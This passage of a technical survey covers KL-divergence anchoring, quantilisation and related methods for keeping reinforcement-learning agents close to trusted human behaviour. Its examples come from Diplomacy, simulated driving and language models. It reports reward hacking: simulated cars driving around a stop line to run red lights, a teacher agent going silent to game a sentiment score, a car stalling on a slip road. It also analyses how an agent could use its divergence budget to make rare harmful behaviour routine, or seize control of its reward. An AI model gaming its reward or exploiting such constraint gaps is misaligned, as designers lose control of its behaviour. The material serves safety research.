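The errors are one standard error, and the ranks come from a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength. The anchored agents clearly outperformed DORA, but the comparison with BRBot is less certain. BRBot learned to beat players that followed the imitation policy, with no penalty on its own choices, and it came within a few points of Diplodocus. Learning with human-like partners may therefore account for much of the benefit. In games among AI agents, both versions of Diplodocus beat BRBot, 28% and 29% to 18%, but five of the eight baseline agents in that test used the same kind of search as Diplodocus.

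Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. Each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. One said that DORA attacked too many people at once and turned them against it.

The tournament measured playing strength among human players, which depends on compatibility with them, but it did not measure restraint. Betraying an ally is legal in Diplomacy, and an anchor learned from human games would include the betrayals.

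More recently, researchers have used this kind of training to build substitutes for human partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides four such agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. An anchored agent handles situations missing from the human games better than a purely imitative one does, while still following human conventions. Researchers can measure a new system's compatibility with human partners by how well it scores when playing with these agents.

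### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to traffic. They took 200 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which gave them about 30 minutes of driving to imitate. The demonstrations came from the self-driving test car that recorded each scene, because its own position data was the most accurate. The paper treats this as human driving, but if software controlled the car for some of it, the anchor partly imitates another automated driver.

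The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The reward did not include terms for lanes, safe distances or traffic rules. The team added a penalty of the second kind, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, with a weight of 0.06 against 0.94 for the ordinary training loss. They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first with the policy controlling every car, and separately with it controlling one car while the rest followed their recorded paths.

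| Policy | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among copies of itself** | | | |
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Self-play only | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Self-play with anchor | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| **Among recorded drivers** | | | |
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play only | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

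The anchored policy did only slightly better than plain self-play when driving among copies of itself, but the anchor nearly halved the collision rate among recorded drivers. The difference was greatest when paths crossed. On the training scenes, plain self-play cars whose paths crossed at least one other car's collided 40% to 65% of the time, while the anchored cars' collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points above their rate among copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the anchored cars anticipated others better and kept more distance.

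The experiment therefore measured compatibility, although with recordings instead of people. Recorded cars can't brake or swerve, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. The imitation policy also often left the road, and anchoring to it made the anchored policy do so a little more.

### Driving well without human data

Later work showed that agents can learn to drive well without imitating anyone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. It set records on three driving benchmarks, including one in which the other cars followed the paths of recorded human drivers. Across the 44,097 scenes in that benchmark, the team judged only 5 collisions to be both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault. When Gigaflow controlled all the traffic and was set to drive cautiously,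 it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

Gigaflow's designers did write human conventions into the reward. Besides rewarding progress and penalising collisions, it encouraged cars to keep to the centre of their lane, and penalised running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. The reward weights varied from car to car, so each policy had to cope with both careful and reckless neighbours. These results suggest that compatibility does not need demonstrations, at least where designers can write down the important conventions.

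Self-play also now needs much less compute. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, nearly solved a training set of thousands of Waymo scenes in a day on one graphics card. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that act on images, training them with a version of DAgger.

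Self-play may not teach a policy a convention that the reward omits. In a partial attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using much smaller networks and far less simulated driving. Their reward had no term for the lines where cars on side roads should give way. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter.

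The cars had found a way to avoid each other that human drivers would not expect. They would have scored perfectly in a test with copies of themselves, so such tests are a poor measure of compatibility with human drivers.

### Stronger anchors and more practice

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small imitation policy with a large model of human traffic that takes the whole scene as input. It penalised $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, the same direction as in the formula. On a benchmark that measures realism by comparing simulated traffic with recordings, plain self-play scored 0.710, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast.

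Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for actions that the model considered likely. On its own this did not help, and it made the driving less varied. The definition of the KL divergence explains why:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \tau(a) + \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

A reward for likely actions reduces only the first term, and always choosing the most likely action minimises that term. The second term favours a spread of actions. For the tennis demonstrator who plays 90% forehands, the likelihood reward alone would produce a player who never hits a backhand, while the full penalty would preserve the mix of shots.

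The realism score measures resemblance to recorded traffic, so it is only indirect evidence of compatibility. Acceptable driving can also score poorly. In one scene, the simulated car received a low score for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving an anchor needs. They gave each policy 20 billion steps of practice, or about 63 years, compared with 140 million steps in total for the 2024 study. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. These are the results among recorded road users in 10,000 new scenes:

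| Training | Driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

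Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little further. The anchored policies again left the road more often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of safe arrivals hardly changed. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

*TerraZero* (2026), another self-play project without demonstrations, objects that an anchor ties a policy to the recorded driving and keeps it from exploring further. The 2026 results partly answer this objection, because the anchored policies drove much better than the imitation policies they were anchored to. They don't show whether an anchor would limit a policy trained on a reward as detailed as Gigaflow's.

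### Evidence on restraint

The restraint in these experiments shows most clearly in how hard the cars hit things. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the sudden change in speed at each at-fault collision. It exceeded 15 miles per hour, the point at which serious injuries become much more likely, in 23.3% of the plain self-play policy's 213 collisions and 2.0% of the anchored policy's 62. The reward penalised scrapes and high-speed crashes equally, so it gave the policy no direct reason to prefer a scrape. The exact figures need some caution because the paper reports an average change of 2.1 metres per second for plain self-play, while the shares it gives imply at least 2.5.

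Slower driving probably explains much of the difference. Later rewards count for less, so a policy gains by arriving early. The plain self-play cars finished in an average of 38 steps, while the anchored cars took 64. In videos, the plain self-play cars drive through narrow gaps where the anchored cars wait. The reward encouraged this harmful rushing, while the demonstrations discouraged it, so the experiment measured some restraint as well as compatibility.

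Sisask and colleagues found a strategy that looks more deliberate than any tested in the anchoring studies. Their reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and went through on red. The team inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed 16% to this manoeuvre and most of the rest to a difference between the training and test rules. They propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, and suggest using human data for rules that are harder to express, such as giving way properly.

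A human anchor might have discouraged the trick, because human drivers rarely do it. If the reference policy would do it once in 10,000 times, the penalty in the formula makes the trick the agent's usual choice only once it is worth more than $\beta \ln 9{,}999$, or about $9.2\beta$. The two studies by Cornelisse's team used the other direction of the penalty, which is more lenient towards new behaviour as long as the agent also keeps doing the usual things. Half an hour of driving may also contain few red lights with an empty lane alongside, so the imitation policy's probability for the trick could be little more than a guess. Training the Tartu drivers with and without an anchor, and counting how often they drive around the line, would directly test whether the anchor restrains them.

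## How much can closeness to a demonstrator guarantee?

A limit on KL divergence guarantees that an agent never does anything its reference policy never does. It gives much weaker protection against behaviour that is rare in the reference policy, because even a fairly tight limit lets the agent make a very rare behaviour its usual one. The reference policy is also normally a learned imitation of people the designers trust, and an agent can stay close to the imitation while behaving nothing like those people. Theorists have proposed an imitator that would avoid this problem by asking for help when it is uncertain, but nobody knows how to run it on realistic problems.

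### What a budget permits

The Diplomacy and driving agents were penalized for each nat of divergence. A designer can instead cap the total divergence over an episode at $k$ nats. Either way, KL divergence is the standard measure. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers who train language models on human preferences still used it in 2026 to keep a model near its reference policy.

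Let $E$ be an event that depends only on what the agent does, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy brings it about. The cheapest way to make $E$ certain is to act as the reference policy does in the episodes where $E$ happens. Each of those episodes becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. The agent can afford this whenever

$$p \ge e^{-k}$$

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can therefore guarantee any behavior that the reference policy produces at least once in 22,026 episodes. With 20 nats, the threshold falls to once in 485 million.

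A divergence of 10 nats over an episode can look very small per step. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) relates steps to whole trajectories using the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the divergence for an episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent that diverges from its reference by 0.04 nats per step therefore reaches 10 nats in 250 steps.

Making an event happen in only a fraction $f$ of episodes costs less:

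$$f \ln\frac{f}{p} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-p}$$

A KL budget of 10 nats lets the agent raise the probability of an event from one in a billion under the reference policy to 52%. The budget guarantees that an event happens in fewer than 1% of episodes only if the reference policy gives it a probability of less than 1 in $10^{437}$. A KL budget is therefore a poor defence against a disaster that would be unacceptable even once in a hundred episodes, unless the reference policy makes that disaster almost impossible.

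An agent can use up such a budget without sophisticated training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a program draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper limit of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats on the resulting divergence. For $n = 60{,}000$, the limit is about 10 nats. If 1 in 22,026 of the reference policy's responses is an exploit, a sample of that size has a 93% chance of containing at least one.

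### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter kind of closeness while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A quantiliser ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. If the trusted distribution is a demonstrator's behaviour, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks from the tenth of the demonstrator's actions that best serve the written goal. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the expected cost of relying on this quantiliser is at most 10 times that of relying on the trusted distribution, or at most 100 times if $q = 0.01$.

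The proof is short. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that an action does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If a demonstrator causes an average of €1 of unmeasured damage per decision, the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes an average of at most €10 per decision. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or has written it down.

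A quantiliser's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, ignoring ties, so $q = 1/22{,}026$ corresponds to 10 nats. But the quantiliser limits how much likelier any single action can become, while a KL budget limits only the average increase in log-probability over the agent's actions. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution, this quantiliser would cause it at most 2.2 times in 100,000, while an agent with a 10-nat budget could cause it up to 52% of the time.

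The guarantee requires that harm is never negative, so that one action's hidden benefits can't offset another's hidden damage. If half of a demonstrator's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the average is zero, yet a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ might pick only from the harmful half. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

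Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how the guarantee weakens. If the demonstrator's hidden reward averages at least $-k$ (here an amount of reward, not a number of nats) and no action has a hidden reward above $c$, the quantiliser can lose at most

$$\frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}$$

in hidden reward. With $q = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the worst loss is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 55 if they can be as large as 5. If they have no upper limit, the quantiliser has no guarantee at all. Plain imitation keeps one, because it reproduces the demonstrator's average.

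The bound also applies to a whole plan if the agent chooses the plan as a unit. An agent that instead makes ten decisions in a row, each from its best tenth, can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely as the demonstrator would. Many harms depend on a sequence of actions, as when a robot carries the box of photographs to the bin, so the designer should quantilise whole plans, although they are harder to rank and sample. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that extends the idea to repeated decisions in environments with a finite number of states, and shows that the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

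Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forwards when it was supposed to hop. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring human recordings. In all three tasks, they did better by the intended measure than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with $q = 0.01$. In pinball, the one task that met the theorem's assumptions, they did somewhat worse than imitation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case, but a designer can't use the theorem to predict where quantilisation will help.

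### An imitation of a person is not the person

The KL budget and the quantiliser's bound are both relative to a distribution that the designer trusts. In practice, the designer has recordings of people and a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use a coin example to show why a small divergence from the model does little to guarantee a small divergence from the people.

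An agent can be close to an imitator that is close to a person, yet far from the person, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose a person always plays tails, and an imitator that has watched for a while gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only $-\ln 0.995$, or about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes plays heads, which the person never does.

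Better training of the usual kind can't guarantee that an imitator is safe. An imitator learns to give high probability to the actions that people took, which makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small. Safety depends on the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{imitator} \,\|\, \text{person})$, because the danger comes from actions that people never take. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* points out that an agent's divergence from an expert can't be calculated from demonstrations alone, since it requires the expert's probabilities for the agent's actions.

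*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* studies how a student policy can learn to be close to its teacher in this harder direction, and needs extra assumptions. When the data consist of the teacher's actions, it assumes a limit on how much more likely a trajectory can be under the student than under the teacher. Differences multiply across steps, so even if no single action is more than about 1% more likely under the student, a 1,000-step trajectory can be 22,000 times as likely.

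### Little constraint after something new

The coin example shows that the gap can exist. Cohen and colleagues prove that a capable agent could exploit it, at least against an idealised imitator.

Their imitator considers every computer program that could model the person. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple models count for more. As the imitator observes the person, it raises the weights of programs that predicted the person's actions well and lowers the others. Its own probability for an action is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. This is Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

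Now take some event $E$ that has never happened before. For each program in the collection, there is a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on pursues the written reward. The twin is longer by

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The first two terms are for the reward function and the event. The third is for a number that tells the twin's search when it has found a good enough plan, and $d$ covers a fixed amount of code, such as the search procedure itself.

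Until $E$ happens, the twin and the original make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them. The twins therefore keep at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. When $E$ occurs, the imitator's probability $\xi(a)$ for any sequence of actions satisfies

$$\xi(a) > 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the reward-seeking policy. Taking logarithms shows that $\pi^*$ diverges from the imitator by less than $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats. An agent can thus earn nearly the maximum reward at a limited cost in divergence, however the person would have behaved.

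The theorem does not give a typical value for $\Delta$. If the extra code took 800 bits, the length of 100 characters of text, the divergence would be up to 555 nats, and a lifetime budget of 10 or 20 nats would not cover it. But this divergence doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards, so an allowance of 0.04 nats per step would reach 555 nats after about 14,000 steps. The agent could also follow the imitator exactly until something new happened, and then use its whole accumulated allowance at once.

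Whether the result is dangerous depends on what behavior earns nearly the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues consider a real-world agent that could permanently secure its reward by taking control of the process that provides it. They assume, drawing on earlier arguments, that only such strategies would come close to the maximum. The theorem would be harmless for an agent whose reward described well what its designers want.

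More recordings of the person help very little. The amount of data affects the bound only because simple events get used up as time passes, and the remaining new ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. This is because even a very distant moment can have a short description, such as "step number $10^{100}$". For comparison, $\ln(\ln t)$ only about doubles as $t$ rises from a million to $10^{100}$, and the complexity eventually grows more slowly than that.

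The proof does not show that a simple new event will happen soon, and the one in this example would never happen in practice. Cohen and colleagues instead cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event, is simpler than KL divergence but does worse, so the theorem is not a reason to switch to it. With a total variation cap of 0.01, an agent could do something disastrous 1% of the time even if its reference were a perfect copy of a person who never would. A KL limit against the same perfect copy would forbid this. The quantiliser's stricter kind of closeness has the same problem as KL divergence if its trusted distribution is this imitator, because the inequality above limits the ratio $\pi^*(a)/\xi(a)$ for every sequence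 of actions.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available model from Mistral, played the student. A separate program rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (word fragments). The reference policy was also Mixtral, without further training.

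The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. The team therefore built the limit into the agent's network, which tracked how much of the episode's budget remained and could use only part of it on the next token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

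The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student tended to reply with nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a rating of 0.5. Silent exchanges can still earn a higher total because they are short, so more of them fit into an episode. With invented numbers, if a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, and a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5, an episode that fits six friendly exchanges, for a total of 5.4, could instead fit 32 silent ones, for a total of 16.

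The agents used most of their budget in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more empty turns, so continuing the pattern uses almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the agents could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Agents with 10 nats had too little budget for this switch, and they kept the conversation silent less reliably.

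Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better teacher. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher better | Less optimised teacher more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against 10 nats | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Reference policy against 20 nats | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

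The team then doubled the length of the episode and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, whereas the teacher should have become more normal if divergence per token were what mattered. So when a developer reports a low divergence per token, the agent may have changed completely near the start and then followed a pattern that adds little further divergence.

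The people whose writing trained Mixtral probably behave differently from its imitation of them. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If so, an agent that always does this is more than 10 nats from the human data while being within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how often real teachers do this, and the agents within 10 nats of Mixtral were not always silent. As the one-in-a-billion example shows, a policy that does something only half the time can stay within 10 nats of the human data even if people do it far less often than one time in 22,000.

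The experiment left several parts of the theory untested. No unprecedented event triggered the change in behaviour. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour in its own right, so the result does not confirm that strategies are simple because they nearly maximise reward. The agent had no means of interfering with its reward, and the only harm was that the teacher was rude. The experiment does support the claim that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability, and can make it routine with a KL divergence from the imitator of a few nats.

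### An imitator that asks for help

The problem arises when an imitator assigns too much probability to an action the person would never take. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already proposed an imitator that avoids this by underestimating the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person, ranked by how well they have predicted the person's actions so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

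In the coin example, suppose two models remain plausible, one that always plays tails and one that plays heads 1% of the time. The minimum probability across the two models is 0 for heads and 0.99 for tails, so the imitator plays tails 99% of the time, asks for help 1% of the time and never plays heads on its own.

If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator's probability for an action can't be higher than the person's. Lowering the probabilities in the reference can only increase the divergence from it, so

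$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{person})$$

Any agent that stays within its budget against the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget against the person. The 2024 paper proposes using this imitator as the reference policy, which it summarizes as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

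The inequality holds only while the correct model stays in the set. The imitator drops a model when its weight, as a fraction of the combined weight of the models ranked at least as high, falls below a threshold the designer chooses. If the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million and the threshold is just under one in a billion, it has at least a 99.9% chance of staying in the set forever. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more wrong models, which leads to more requests for help. The designer also has to assume that the correct model is in the original collection and guess its starting weight.

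The imitator's questions become rarer with experience. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite expected total. This rules out a constant rate of questions, but the questions may never stop. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

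A toy example in the 2021 paper shows how rarely an imitator may need to ask for help. A travel agent with three fussy clients chooses four features for each restaurant recommendation, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client wanted a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the travel agent handled only about 4% of the recommendations.

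In a realistic setting, the collection of models would be far too large to search. Cohen and colleagues could not test the cautious imitator with a language model, and they write that tractable versions may need new ideas. One could train several models and take the minimum over them, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all share a blind spot.

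*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers a form of caution that developers can use now, but applies it to the reward instead of the imitator. The method is meant to reduce reward hacking in best-of-$n$ sampling. It builds on random network distillation, which uses a network's prediction errors to detect unfamiliar inputs. The paper's proofs cover a deliberately simplified model. A cautious reward may make an exploit less attractive, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour stays close to a person's.

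Even a perfect cautious imitator would restore only the original guarantee. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could still take any behaviour that the person shows once in 22,026 episodes and repeat it in every episode. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the agent will sometimes have to stop and ask, and that staying close to human behaviour could limit how well a very capable agent performs.

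### When errors in the reward can be extreme

A KL limit can also fail with a perfect reference policy if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the agent's reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of the agent's behaviour and $X$ is an error, and examines how $V$ changes when the agent maximises $U$ while staying near its reference policy.

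How much closeness to a demonstrator can guarantee depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. An agent can raise its average reward by at least about 10 if it reaches rewards above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise follows the reference policy. The table shows how far, in nats, this moves the agent from each of two reference policies. Rewards under the first exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and rewards under the second with probability $e^{-t}$, which is not.

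| Reward level $t$ | How often the agent exceeds it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence as the agent aims for rarer and more extreme rewards, and the required divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, the average reward can be as high as one likes at a divergence as small as one likes. The agent still behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so if the true value has a light tail, it ends up no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation doesn't improve the true value. The rare episodes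 with extreme rewards could also do damage, but the theorem doesn't require it.

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent, and they show that weaker conditions can sound sufficient without being so. For example, suppose a reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre responses. If those errors vary more widely than quality does, the highest-scoring responses will be overrated mediocre ones.

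Kwa and colleagues also tested existing reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for sequences that would get undeservedly high rewards. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.026. A stronger search might have found a worse case. Heavy tails are common in some real rewards, such as financial returns, where capping the reward would remove the agent's incentive to avoid huge losses.

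Capping works where extreme values carry no information. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the teacher's reward for a reply never exceeded 1, so heavy tails can't explain the silence. The two results describe separate weaknesses, so fixing one does not fix the other.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence:

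$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_a \pi(a) \left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

Here $\tau$ is the reference policy and the order $\alpha$ is greater than 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. As $\alpha$ grows, the divergence depends more on the largest ratio $\pi(a)/\tau(a)$, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, a limit on the divergence becomes the quantiliser's limit on every ratio. For the heavy-tailed policy in the table, the order-2 divergence rises from 9.2 nats at $t = 100$ to 11.5 at 1,000 and 18.4 at 1,000,000, so the policy can no longer reach rarer and more extreme rewards with only a small divergence.

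Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the gain in written reward for a broad family of heavy tails, those that fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. They also trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. With a KL penalty, the written reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Higher orders of Rényi divergence brought the two scores closer together. Because the penalty's weight was the same at every order and Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, some of the improvement may come from a larger penalty rather than its shape.

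A Rényi budget does not change which events an agent can make certain. Suppose an event has probability $p$ under the reference policy. The agent can make it certain by acting as the reference policy does when the event happens. The ratio of the agent's probability to the reference policy's is then $1/p$ for every outcome the agent can produce, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ at every order. A budget of ten nats is still enough to make certain an event that has a 1 in 22,026 chance under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a behaviour too high a probability, the agent can still adopt that behaviour with little divergence.

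## What happens when learned systems are held close to trusted behaviour?

In most experiments, penalising a learned system for departing from trusted behaviour prevents the worst reward hacking. In simulated traffic, medicine and public health, agents mostly did better when the penalty covered the states they visited as well as their actions. Some developers of language models now omit the penalty when a program can check the answers, and researchers have proposed substitutes for the penalty when a program can't. Developers can also train a model directly on examples of good conduct. In Anthropic's experiments, these worked much better when they included the reasons for acting well.

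### A definition of reward hacking

The reward a designer writes is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a trusted base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

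The correlation requirement rules out rewards that never made sense, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy also provides a threshold, so an agent that beats it has not hacked its reward, even if its results are mediocre.

In one of the team's simulations, a few automated cars share a motorway and its slip road with human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But an automated car trained on average speed stops on the slip road and stays there. Traffic on the motorway speeds up because nobody merges into it, while the cars stuck on the slip road never arrive.

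### A bound on the damage

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can't do worse than the base policy by more than a certain amount, which depends on how far its state distribution has moved. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}$$

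Let $G$ be the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is $r$, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance $1 - r^2$ under the base policy. A change in the state distribution can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

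Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward has risen by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8$, or 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward could have fallen by up to 0.375 standard deviations.

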